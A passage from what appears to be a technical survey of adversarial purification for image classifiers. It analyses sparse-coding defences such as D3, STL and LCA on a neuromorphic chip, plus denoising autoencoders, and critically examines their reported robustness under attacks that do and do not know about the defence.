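The first atom, $d_1$, is uniform brightness and the second is a stripe pattern. They are orthonormal, so soft thresholding gives the exact code. The image is $3d_1$, which is four pixels of 1.5 each. The threshold $\lambda$ is 0.25, and an attack can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$. Both atoms have $\|d\|_1 = 2$, so an attack can change the projection onto either atom by at most 0.2.

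| Input | Projections on $d_1$, $d_2$ | Code | Rebuilt pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3, 0 | 2.75, 0 | 1.375 each |
| Perturbed along $d_2$ | 3, 0.2 | 2.75, 0 | 1.375 each |
| Perturbed along $d_1$ | 3.2, 0 | 2.95, 0 | 1.475 each |

Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.1. The stripes disappear because their coefficient, 0.2, is below the threshold of 0.25. The extra brightness remains because soft thresholding subtracts 0.25 from both 3 and 3.2, so the rebuilt images still differ by 0.1 at every pixel. Within the budget, this purifier fully protects a classifier whose answer depends on the stripes, but it doesn't protect one whose answer depends on brightness.

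### Two ways through

The extra brightness in the example remains because it adds to a coefficient that the code keeps anyway. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it removes that coefficient, which is needed to represent the image.

A perturbation can also change which atoms the code uses. Suppose the four-pixel image also contains faint stripes, with a projection of 0.2 on $d_2$. The clean code omits them. An attacker who adds another 0.2 raises the projection to 0.4, which is above the threshold, so stripes appear in the rebuilt image. Under soft thresholding their weight is 0.15, less than the attacker added. Under hard thresholding it is 0.4, twice what the attacker added, because the code now also includes the original 0.2 that the purifier would have removed.

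Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, give a condition that rules out this second route for an image made of exactly $K$ orthonormal atoms, when the purifier keeps the $K$ largest projections. If $c$ is the size of the smallest projection it keeps, the selection cannot change as long as

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon} > 2\max_k \|d_k\|_1$$

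The factor of 2 is there because an attacker can lower a kept projection and raise a dropped one at the same time. In the four-pixel example with no faint stripes, the left side is 30 and the right side is 4.

Real images are only approximately sparse, and many of their projections are close to the cut-off, so a perturbation could change which atoms are kept. But when Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared the kept atoms before and after attacks on handwritten digits, the selection stayed roughly the same for most images. The distribution of overlap was also almost identical for images on which the defence failed and those on which it worked. In these tests, changes in the selection therefore don't seem to explain most of the failures, which suggests that the perturbations got through by altering the values of the kept coefficients.

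### Keeping K of N coefficients

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much damage remains from perturbations of that kind. The classifier computes a single score $w^\top x$ from an image of $N$ numbers. With no defence, the best attack again follows the signs of the weights, $e = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and changes the score by about $\epsilon\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the average magnitude of a weight.

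They then put a purifier in front of the classifier. The purifier keeps the $K$ largest of $N$ wavelet coefficients and rebuilds the image from them. If the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients are kept, the classifier receives the original image plus $Pe$, where $P$ projects the perturbation onto the $K$ kept atoms. When an attacker doesn't know about the purifier and still uses $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, each kept atom contributes about $\epsilon\mu$ on average to the attack's effect. The total is about $\epsilon\mu K$, so the purifier reduces the effect to $K/N$ of its original size. Keeping 2% of the coefficients would remove 98% of the effect.

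An attacker who knows the purifier can do better. The score changes by $w^\top P e$, which equals $(Pw)^\top e$, so the best perturbation is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Pw)$. It is aimed only at the part of the classifier's weights that the kept atoms can express. Its effect is

$$\epsilon\|Pw\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_{k\ \mathrm{kept}} |d_k^\top w| \cdot \epsilon\|d_k\|_1$$

The right-hand side multiplies the earlier limit for each kept atom by how strongly the classifier responds to that atom. If the $\ell_1$ norms of the atoms grow no faster than $\log N$, the effect is at most on the order of $K$ times a power of $\log N$, which is still far below $N$ for large images.

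The result is much weaker without compact atoms. If every atom spreads evenly over the whole image and the classifier's weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, $\|Pw\|_1$ is about $\mu\sqrt{KN}$, and the purifier reduces the attack only to a fraction $\sqrt{K/N}$ of its original effect. If the purifier keeps 2% of the coefficients, an informed attacker would retain 14% of that effect, seven times as much as an uninformed one. Marzi and colleagues therefore expect wavelets, which are compact, to work better than the wide cosine waves used in JPEG compression.

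The proof also assumes that images are exactly $K$-sparse in a known orthonormal basis, that the attack doesn't change which atoms are selected, and that the classifier's weights are independent random numbers centred on zero. The last assumption seems the hardest to defend. Training gives a classifier large weights on patterns that distinguish the classes, and a sparse code may well keep these patterns. In the extreme case where $w$ is a combination of the kept atoms, $Pw = w$ and the purifier doesn't weaken the attack at all.

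The method did well on an easy task, in which Marzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the purifier, an attack with a budget of about an eighth of the brightness range reduced accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. With a purifier that kept 2% of the coefficients and a classifier retrained on purified images, accuracy was 98.59% on clean images, 97.31% when the attacker knew only the classifier, and 94.62% when the attacker also knew the purifier.

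The group argues that a small perturbation flips few of a neural network's internal switches, so the network behaves almost like a linear classifier near any given image. The results for neural networks depend much more on the attack. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), a short companion paper, tested a four-layer network that classified all ten digits. Its accuracy was 84.04% at a budget of 0.25, under a one-step attack that took the purifier into account. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues later tested the same type of network with a different wavelet and a smaller budget of 0.2. Accuracy was 85.35% under FGSM and about 75% under attacks with many small steps, but only 61.04% under PGD with 100 random restarts. The undefended network scored 5.12% under that last attack, so the purifier clearly helped, but accuracy was still falling as the attacks improved. The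 digits are also white strokes on a black background, which makes them unusually easy to code sparsely.

The 61.04% accuracy came from an attack that repeatedly re-estimated which atoms the perturbed image would use. Accuracy was 65.48% under a version that used only the atoms of its current input, and 64.62% under one that treated the purifier as the identity function. Re-estimating the atoms therefore lowered accuracy by about four more points, which is small compared with the drop that all three versions caused.

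### Whether perturbations are hard to code sparsely

The case for sparse coding assumes that perturbations are dense, meaning they need many atoms. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory of why this would be true for ordinary networks. They model each image as a sparse combination of features. They prove that ordinary training of a simple two-layer network gives each neuron a large component along one feature and tiny components along nearly all the others. A clean image contains few features, so the tiny components hardly matter. But when a perturbation adds a little of every feature, the effects of these components add up and the network fails. Adversarial training removes most of the tiny components.

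They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with three real networks. They coded 100 images and the perturbations computed for them using the Lasso, another name for the sparse coding objective with an $\ell_1$ penalty. They varied $\lambda$ to see how the error changed with the number of atoms. The dictionary consisted of features from adversarially trained networks. One such dictionary could rebuild recognisable images using about 4% of its features or fewer. Perturbations computed against ordinary networks needed more atoms than those computed against adversarially trained networks, and the latter perturbations looked much more like real images.

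Allen-Zhu and Li found that the dictionary could reproduce the first group of perturbations almost perfectly when allowed enough atoms, so the result doesn't come from a limit on what the dictionary can express. They also rescaled all the perturbations to a mean and spread similar to those of real images, so differences in size don't explain it either.

These findings support sparse coding as a defence against classifier-only attacks on an ordinary network. They give weaker support for a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, because the perturbations that fool such a classifier are easier to code. They also don't show what happens when the attacker knows the purifier. The perturbations in the experiment were dense because of how ordinary networks respond to their inputs, whereas an attack computed through a sparse coder tends to change the input along the atoms that the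 coder keeps. The dictionary also matters, because most purifiers learn theirs from images alone and not from an adversarially trained network.

*On The Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks And Sparse Representations* (Weitzner and Giryes, 2023) partly supports the theory that adversarial perturbations are dense. In an artificial setting with a known random dictionary, Weitzner and Giryes used PGD to attack a LISTA network, then coded the perturbations with the Lasso. The perturbations needed more atoms, with larger weights, than random noise of the same size. This evidence is only indirect because the attack targeted the sparse coder rather than a classifier.

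Their other results suggest that attackers could target the dictionary itself. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and examined the sparse code of an attacked image, using a dictionary learned separately from the classifier. The attack changed the code much more than random noise of the same size did, and the largest changes were in coefficients that had been close to zero. The attack therefore changed which atoms the code used, even though it was computed without any knowledge of the dictionary.

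Over the whole test set, the perturbations aligned strongly with some atoms and hardly at all with others. Alignment varied much less across atoms for random noise, and also for the same perturbations when Weitzner and Giryes compared them with a random dictionary. The strongly aligned atoms also tended to be nearly redundant as a group, so large changes in their weights could almost cancel out in the image, producing a perturbation that was small in pixels but large in the code.

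To test the connection in reverse, Weitzner and Giryes built perturbations from the dictionary and a simple linear classifier trained on the codes, without using the target network. These perturbations reduced the accuracy of standard networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 more than random noise did, and more than an existing method for making one perturbation work on many images. They were weaker than the best attacks, but Weitzner and Giryes say they were not trying to outperform those.

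The two sets of findings are compatible. A perturbation can be spread unevenly over many atoms, and a coder can discard most of it while the rest changes which atoms are selected. The stopping rule also matters. In the artificial setting, orthogonal matching pursuit was more sensitive to the transferred attack than to noise when it ran until the error was small enough. When it stopped after a fixed number of atoms, the attack did no more harm than noise, because the limit excluded most of the extra atoms. An attack computed against the pursuit itself might have done more harm.

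A large change in the code can also produce only a small change in the rebuilt image. For example, if two atoms are nearly identical, moving a weight of 3 from one to the other changes the code a lot but barely changes the image. Redundant atoms are therefore a more direct problem for a classifier that takes the code as input than for one that takes only the rebuilt image.

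## Rebuilding the image from a sparse code

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups built purifiers that code an image sparsely, rebuild it from the code and give the result to a classifier. Most of their tests used attackers who didn't know about the purifier, and accuracy was much lower in the few tests where the attacker did. Researchers have since largely moved to other methods. According to *Fragile by Design* (2025), recent advances in purification have come mainly from diffusion models.

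### Denoising with a learned dictionary

Mitro, Bridge and Prestwich (2018), in *Denoising Dictionary Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations*, applied ordinary image denoising to attacked images. They learned a dictionary from overlapping 8-by-8 patches. To clean an attacked image, they coded each patch with orthogonal matching pursuit, rebuilt the patches from the codes and reassembled the image. They set the number of atoms by rule of thumb, at 38 for handwritten digits and 2 for CIFAR-10. These are probably limits on the atoms used per patch, since the paper describes the dictionaries as overcomplete. If so, the digit codes were not very sparse, because each patch has only 64 pixels.

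They tested five networks without retraining them. On CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced a residual network's accuracy from 76.11% to below 1%, and denoising brought it back to 70.06%. On digits, the same kind of network went from 93.79% to 1.95% and back to 74.27%. Denoising helped much less against JSMA, an attack that alters the pixels with the most influence on the output. The residual network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose only from 56.87% to 60.16%.

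These numbers are hard to interpret. All the attacks targeted the classifier alone. The results don't include clean images passed through the denoiser, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Judging by the paper's notation, Mitro and colleagues learned the dictionary from the unperturbed test images, then used it to restore attacked copies of the same images. They also give the strength of FGSM as 0.3, but their formula multiplies this number by the gradient rather than by the gradient's sign, so 0.3 does not limit how much each pixel can change.

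### D3: rebuilding patches from other photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018), in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, took patch denoising to the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The atoms in their system, D3, are pieces of real photographs. D3 cuts the image into overlapping patches and treats each one as follows:

1. Compare the patch with every atom in a first dictionary and choose the atom with the largest projection, positive or negative.
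2. Subtract that atom, multiplied by its projection, from the patch.
3. Do the same to the remainder with a second dictionary, then a third, until the code has four or five atoms.
4. Add up the chosen atoms to get the new patch.

D3 then averages the pixels wherever patches overlap. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it never readjusts the weights of atoms it has already chosen.

The program fills the first dictionary by sampling patches from training images, favouring places where the classifier's output is most sensitive to the pixels. It keeps a patch only if the atoms collected so far would leave more than 85% of its length unexplained. It builds each later dictionary in the same way from what the earlier ones leave unexplained. Each dictionary holds 10,000 to 40,000 atoms.

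The researchers wanted the clean and attacked versions of a patch to lead to the same atoms, which is more likely when the atoms differ a lot from each other. With two atoms per patch, the share of patches rebuilt almost identically from both versions was 0.88 when the second atom came from a dictionary of remainders and 0.80 when both came from a single dictionary. Favouring sensitive places improved classification accuracy by 4%, but it may help an informed attacker because the classifier then responds strongly to the kept atoms.

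Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also offer a geometric argument. If D3 acts like a projection from $d$ dimensions onto $m$ near a given image, then under some conditions on the classifier, an attacker needs a perturbation up to $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large. With non-overlapping patches of $P \times P$ pixels and $\kappa$ atoms each, $m = \kappa d/P^2$, so the factor is $P/\sqrt{\kappa}$. For 16-by-16 patches and four atoms, this is 8. But the patches in D3 overlap by 75%, so there are about sixteen times as many patches and weights. By the same formula, the factor could be as low as 2, although averaging the overlapping patches may remove some more of the perturbation.

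They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier on D3's output and set the $\ell_2$ size of each perturbation to 0.06 times that of the image. If the perturbation is spread evenly over an image of medium brightness, it changes every pixel value by about 8 out of 255. The table shows accuracy under DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for a small change that alters the predicted label.

| Atoms per dictionary | Atoms per patch | Clean | Attack from a separate network | Attack on the fine-tuned classifier |
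|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5 | 71.8% | 63.1% | 58.7% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 70.8% | 64.6% | 62.3% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 69.0% | 64.8% | 64.4% |

Smaller dictionaries and shorter codes lowered clean accuracy by almost three points and raised accuracy under the classifier-only attack by almost six. Shortening the code further eventually lowers accuracy on attacked images too, because the rebuilt picture becomes too poor to classify. Four atoms per patch worked best against DeepFool.

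D3 did much worse when the attacker also knew about it. The researchers used BPDA with the identity function in place of D3's derivative, and DeepFool reduced accuracy to 13.0%. They then randomised D3 so that, for each patch, it considered only a random fifth of the atoms and chose randomly between the two best matches. This raised accuracy to 34.3%, but their description of the attack doesn't mention averaging over random draws. If the attack didn't do this, 34.3% is probably too high, as the figure for ME-Net was.

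### The Sparse Transformation Layer

Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, replaced D3's thousands of atoms with 64 learned filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. Their Sparse Transformation Layer (STL) sits between the image and the first layer of the classifier. It codes the whole image at once by solving a problem of the form

$$\min_{z}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\Big\|x_c - \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_{i,c} * z_i\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|z_i\|_1$$

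Here $x_c$ is one colour channel of the image, $f_{i,c}$ is the part of filter $i$ for that channel, and $z_i$ is a map of weights that sets where the filter appears and how strongly. The symbol $*$ means convolution, which places a weighted copy of the filter at every position and adds up the copies. The penalty $\lambda$ is normally 0.2. The classifier receives the rebuilt image, which is the sum of all the placed filters.

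Sun and colleagues wanted few filters because they noticed that extra ones tend to learn fine, high-frequency patterns, which can rebuild almost anything, including a perturbation. When they added filters, accuracy rose on clean images and fell on attacked ones. Filter size made little difference. But even 64 filters allow a lot of freedom, because each can appear anywhere in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and its code has about 65,000 possible weights, so whether the code excludes a perturbation depends heavily on $\lambda$.

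A small set of filters can't represent every kind of photograph well, so Sun and colleagues divided the training images into groups and learned separate filters for each. To form the groups, they trained a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover an original image from a noisy copy, and put images with similar encodings together. They used four groups for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. For a new image, the system finds the training images with the nearest encodings and uses the filters from the most common group among them.

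The grouping helped only a little. Under the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 88.0% with grouping and 87.5% with one set of filters for all images. Grouping also gives an attacker another target, since a perturbation could be designed to make the autoencoder choose the wrong filters. Sun and colleagues avoided rebuilding images with a generative network because such networks are open to attack, but their autoencoder is also a network. They found that clean and attacked copies of an image usually had similar encodings.

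### What retraining the classifier adds

Sun and colleagues tested each purifier with two kinds of VGG-16 classifier, an ordinary one and one trained on purified images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for STL with grouping, for MagNet, which rebuilds the image with an autoencoder, and for PixelDefend, which uses a generative model. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation. The $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations was at most 0.04 times that of the image for BIM and CW, and 0.08 times for FGSM.

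| Purifier | Classifier | Clean | BIM | CW | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 93.0% | 18.0% | 9.4% | 58.2% |
| MagNet | unchanged | 90.4% | 43.1% | 48.5% | 61.5% |
| MagNet | retrained | 92.1% | 77.1% | 85.9% | 73.9% |
| PixelDefend | unchanged | 85.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| PixelDefend | retrained | 90.4% | 85.2% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| STL | unchanged | 83.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% | 71.0% |
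| STL | retrained | 90.1% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Retraining the classifier raised STL's accuracy against BIM by almost 13 points and MagNet's by 34. It also put STL ahead of PixelDefend, which had done better against BIM when the classifier was unchanged. Someone who puts STL in front of an existing classifier without retraining it should expect about 75% accuracy in this test, not the 88% in the paper's main comparison.

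Part of the gain comes from training the classifier to handle the purifier's side effects. STL blurs images, and an ordinary classifier loses more than nine points of accuracy on blurred clean images. Retraining recovers most of that loss. But this can't explain much of MagNet's improvement, because MagNet hardly affected clean accuracy before retraining. Retraining with MagNet added less than two points on clean images, compared with 34 on images attacked with BIM.

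Another likely reason is that the attack targeted a different network. Sun and colleagues describe the retrained comparison as a test against unknown black-box attacks, and the undefended accuracies are identical in both sets of results, so they seem to have attacked the ordinary classifier both times. If so, the perturbations in the retrained comparison were made for a network with different weights, and some would have failed even without a purifier.

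The D3 paper gives an idea of how large this effect can be with its results for image quilting, another group's purifier that rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones. With a retrained classifier, quilting kept 65.2% accuracy when DeepFool's perturbations were computed on a separate network, but only 34.5% when they were computed on the retrained classifier itself. The two versions of quilting differed slightly, with clean accuracies of 70.1% and 66.9%, but that difference is small compared with the 31-point drop. D3 itself lost between 0.4 and 4.4 points from the same change, so not every purifier depends on the attacker targeting the wrong network.

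Retraining may also make the classifier more robust, because a network trained only on smoothed images should rely less on fine detail. ME-Net's classifier resisted attacks somewhat even without its purifier, which suggests that this can happen. Attacking STL's retrained classifier directly, with and without the purifier, would show how much each explanation contributes.

The effect was larger on bigger images. Sun and colleagues also used ImageNet-10, a set of ten broad classes they picked from ImageNet. At 128 by 128 pixels, STL's accuracy under FGSM was 47.3% with the unchanged classifier and 74.2% with the retrained one.

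### The trade-off set by the sparsity penalty

Raising $\lambda$ removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Sun and colleagues raised it step by step on ImageNet-10, using FGSM attacks and an unchanged classifier. The rebuilt images became blurrier, accuracy on clean images fell, and the gap between accuracy on clean and attacked images narrowed. A narrow gap alone therefore doesn't prove that a purifier works well.

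The same trade-off applies to the number of atoms D3 uses per patch, and to purifiers that don't use sparse codes. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares two such purifiers, which represent an image as a network of small linked arrays. The existing method, PuTT, rebuilt clean images almost perfectly but kept the perturbation in attacked ones. The new method lost some detail on clean images but removed much more of the perturbation.

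The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on the classifier. A classifier retrained on purified images loses less accuracy to blur, so it can probably tolerate a higher penalty. Tuning $\lambda$ against an attacker who doesn't know the purifier finds the best value only for that attacker. Someone who knows the filters can still target weights that the code has to keep.

### Attacks that account for the layer

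Sun and colleagues acknowledge that STL is highly susceptible to white-box attacks, especially on ImageNet, where its accuracy fell to about 1% under BPDA. Two other purifiers fell to 0% under the same settings.

On CIFAR-10, STL kept 42% accuracy under BPDA at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, while MagNet kept 10% and PixelDefend 9%. However, STL's figure is for a defence combined with adversarial training, and there is no figure for STL without it. Mądry and colleagues had already reached 46% at this budget with adversarial training and no purifier. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it gives no reason to think that STL contributed much of the 42%.

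An appendix to the paper describes an attack that changes the sparse weights and then builds the attacked image from them, so the whole perturbation consists of patterns that STL can reproduce. With one step of FGSM and a perturbation 0.04 times the size of the image, this attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 25.2%. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy to 56.3%.

The paper gives two reasons why STL should resist gradient attacks. First, perturbations tend to be fine-grained, while STL's filters are smooth. Second, the layer is hard to differentiate because its output is the solution to a non-convex optimisation problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly write that an ideal defence should be non-differentiable.

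The differentiation argument is weak. The problem is non-convex only when the filters and the weights change together, and Sun and colleagues themselves note that finding the weights is a convex problem when the filters are fixed. An attacker could solve it with iterated soft thresholding, whose steps have a derivative almost everywhere, and backpropagate through those steps. The attack on the sparse weights is even simpler, because building an image from its weights only involves multiplying and adding.

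The attacker may not need an accurate gradient. Against the wavelet purifier of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, the identity function worked almost as well as the best approximation. A layer that is hard to differentiate mostly just masks the gradient, and STL's own results under BPDA show that this gives little protection.

### LCA on a neuromorphic chip

In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) computed the code with LCA, the algorithm in which active atoms suppress similar ones. They ran it in software and on Loihi, an Intel research chip whose circuits communicate in spikes, as neurons do. Both versions used 112 atoms to rebuild CIFAR-10 images for ordinary, unchanged classifiers.

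The attack changed a single pixel, or three in a second test. It maintains a population of candidate changes, combines them and keeps those that work best against the classifier, so it needs no gradients. Kim and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their ResNet classifier had labelled correctly, and the one-pixel attack reduced its accuracy on them from 100% to 67.5%. The classifier's normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.3%.

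The paper lists the accuracy that each defence gained over the undefended network, and the table adds those gains to the starting accuracy. For software LCA, the table uses the best of the three penalties listed for each network. LARS is another method for solving the same sparse coding problem.

| Defence | ResNet, one pixel | ResNet, three pixels | LeNet, one pixel | DenseNet, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
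| None | 67.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 74.3% |
| LCA in software | 83.2% | 72.8% | 58.6% | 83.7% |
| LCA on Loihi | 76.2% | 66.9% | 75.3% | not listed |
| LARS, 112 atoms | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 82.0% |
| Blur, radius 0.75 | 86.5% | 78.9% | 75.1% | 82.8% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 54.8% | 79.7% |

A simple blur did better than LCA in three of the four tests with software LCA. Kim and colleagues prefer sparse coding because it distorts the image less for each point of accuracy gained, but low distortion has little value if the only goal is a correct label. LCA was also less sensitive to its settings, which is useful to someone who can't tune the defence in advance. On the ResNet, accuracy hardly changed as they raised $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 1.0, although the share of active coefficients fell from 24.65% to 2.83%. Blur gained 19 points with a radius of 0.75 but only 5 with a radius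 of 1.0.

The choice of attack probably explains much of this stability. Learned atoms look like edges and patches of colour, not single odd pixels, so a sparse code will leave out most of a one-pixel change at almost any $\lambda$. An attack that spreads small changes over the whole image can match the atoms, and the results for D3 and STL show that sparsity matters a great deal against such attacks.

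Kim and colleagues left out gradient attacks because, they say, such attacks often distort CIFAR-10 images beyond recognition. The amount of distortion depends on the budget, and at the usual 8/255 it is faint. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the attacks that most other papers on purification use. They could also have used their one-pixel attack to test an attacker who knows about the defense. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs, so they could have run it on LCA and the classifier together and looked for pixel changes that survive the reconstruction.

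The chip's main benefit was efficiency. Kim and colleagues cite speeds 100 to 1,000 times those of an ordinary processor for convolutional sparse coding, with far lower energy use. The hardware also limited quality, because memory requirements forced them to space the patches four pixels apart. Doubling the image's size before coding and shrinking it afterwards reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of 2.5 to 3. In 2026, Kasenbacher and colleagues ran a convolutional version of LCA on the newer Loihi 2 and measured how reconstruction quality trades off against delay and energy.

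### Rebuilding only the fine detail

In *Adaptive Clustering of Robust Semantic Representations for Adversarial Image Purification*, Silva, Das and colleagues (2021) use a filter to separate an image's smooth variation from its fine detail. Their system rebuilds only the detail from a sparse code, then adds it back to the unchanged smooth part. It has a dictionary for each group of similar training images within a class. An adversarially trained network chooses the dictionary, so that a perturbation is less likely to lead to the wrong one.

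On CIFAR-10, the system had 76.8% accuracy against BIM and 87.5% against CW. Silva and colleagues compare these results with 75.3% and 79.1% for STL with an unchanged classifier. On ImageNet-10, they use STL's results with a retrained classifier at 64 by 64 pixels, but with an unchanged one at 128 by 128. At the larger size, their system leads STL by 14 points against BIM, but the lead would be less than 4 points if they had used STL's 83.9% accuracy with a retrained classifier.

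The test sets may also have been very small. All six of the system's accuracies at 64 by 64 pixels are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if Silva and colleagues had used 32 images. Each image would then change the accuracy by about three percentage points. At 128 by 128 pixels, accuracy was higher under DeepFool (90.6%) than on clean images (87.5%), which would also be unsurprising with so few images.

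None of the purification tests used an attacker who knew about the purifier. Silva and colleagues assumed that nobody could get gradients through the sparse coding step, the same assumption that failed for STL. They report a weakness to larger $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which reach the smooth part of the image and so pass through the purifier. They conclude that such images need to be regenerated with an autoencoder or another generative model.

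### Later variants

*Image Defense Algorithm Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) also treats coarse structure and detail separately. The method first replaces the image with a low-rank approximation built from a few broad row-and-column patterns, which removes part of the perturbation. Sparse coding at several scales then removes more of the perturbation and restores texture.

The random encoding network in *Adversarial purification using random encoding networks* (2025) is the closest recent successor. It combines a sparse coding denoiser with random changes to the encoding, and trains the classifier so that its random variants differ from one another. Without adversarial training, its average accuracy against white-box attacks was 63.26% on CIFAR-10 and 59.78% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Adversarial training raised these to 68.27% and 72.39%.

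Those CIFAR-10 figures are far higher than STL's 42%, but they are averages over several attacks. An attacker would use whichever attack works best, so the average overstates robust accuracy unless all the attacks are equally effective. Because the encoding is random, the result also depends on how thoroughly the attacks averaged over random draws, as it did for D3.

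## Cleaning inputs with a single pass through an autoencoder

Researchers had been testing autoencoders as purifiers for seven years when Silva and colleagues suggested them in 2021. An autoencoder replaces the dictionary with two trained networks, an encoder and a decoder, so it cleans each input in a single pass instead of solving an optimisation problem. The computation is also smooth, so an attacker who knows the autoencoder can follow its exact gradient.

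### What a denoising autoencoder learns

Write the autoencoder as $r(x) = g(f(x))$, where $f$ is now the encoder and $g$ the decoder. If the only goal in training is to copy the input, a large enough network can return everything unchanged, including a perturbation. One way to prevent this is a bottleneck, which means that the encoder's output has far fewer numbers than the image. Another is to add random noise to each training image and train the network to return the original:

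$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{x,n}\,\|x - r(x+n)\|_2^2, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. This second kind of training produces a denoising autoencoder.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out the best possible result of this training. For any noisy input, the ideal output is a weighted average of the clean images that could have produced it. When the noise is small, this average is approximately

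$$r^*(x) \approx x + \sigma^2 \, \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is the probability density of clean images, which is high where such images are common. The gradient points in the direction in which $\log p$ rises fastest, so the autoencoder moves each input towards more typical images. An exact version holds for any amount of noise. As *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) explains, it has the same form but uses the density of the noisy images in place of $p$.

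The exact formula shows which perturbations survive. Suppose that the data follow a bell curve centred on zero in every direction, with standard deviation $s$ in one particular direction. Adding noise makes the variance $s^2 + \sigma^2$, and the formula gives

$$r^*(y) = y - \sigma^2 \frac{y}{s^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\, y$$

Any perturbation in that direction shrinks by the same factor. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a perturbation keeps $1/1.25$, or 80%, of its size in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 1, but only $0.01/0.26$, or about 4%, where the standard deviation is 0.1. The small-noise formula would give a factor of $-24$ in the second direction, because the noise there is much larger than the spread of the data. If the data don't vary in a direction, the denoiser removes the perturbation completely, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation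 Learning* (2026) points out.

So a perturbation that resembles real variation between images mostly passes through the autoencoder. Training with more noise doesn't solve this. With $\sigma = 1$, the autoencoder halves the perturbation in the wide direction, but it also halves the variation that distinguishes clean images from one another. A classifier retrained to amplify that variation would also amplify the perturbation.

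Alain and Bengio also show that, for small noise, the training loss is close to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|r(x)-x\|_2^2 + \sigma^2 \Big\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2\Big]$$

The first term rewards leaving clean images unchanged, and the second penalises responses to small changes in the input. These are close to the two requirements for a purifier, but the second term sums the squared responses over all directions, while an attacker needs only one direction in which the response is large.

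Even an ideal denoiser can have such directions. Suppose the data consist of two equally common values, $-1$ and $1$, and $\sigma$ is again 0.5. The best output is then $\tanh(4y)$. Near either value the curve is almost flat, so the denoiser shrinks a tiny perturbation to about 0.5% of its size. Halfway between them the curve is steep, and an input of 0.1 produces an output of 0.38. Both values are plausible originals there, so a small change in the input moves the output much closer to one of them. Few clean images should lie that close to a midpoint, but an attacker who is allowed a large enough perturbation can push one there.

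### The first test

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried autoencoders on handwritten digits. They attacked four classifiers with the smallest perturbations they could find that still caused errors on at least 99% of digits. Blurring the images helped somewhat. A wide blur reduced a convolutional network's error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%.

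They then trained an autoencoder that compressed each digit's 784 pixels into 128 numbers. Its training pairs matched attacked digits with their originals and clean digits with themselves. They also trained ordinary denoising autoencoders on digits corrupted only by random noise. In the table, distortion is their measure of the average perturbation size.

| Classifier | Distortion that fools the classifier | Error after cleaning, autoencoder trained on attacks | Error after cleaning, trained on noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Distortion that fools autoencoder and classifier together |
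|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based network | 0.098 | 2.7% | 11.5% | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.038 |

Both kinds of autoencoder removed most of the errors. The autoencoders trained on attacks also worked on perturbations made for other classifiers, with an error of 9.2% in the worst combination. The denoising autoencoders did worse when trained with five times as much noise, leaving errors of 10.0% to 16.3%.

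The results in the last column of the table are much less encouraging. An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a longer network, and Gu and Rigazio attacked it as one. They needed perturbations only 40% to 59% as large as those needed without the autoencoder, so adding it had made the system easier to fool. They report the same weakness for the denoising autoencoders.

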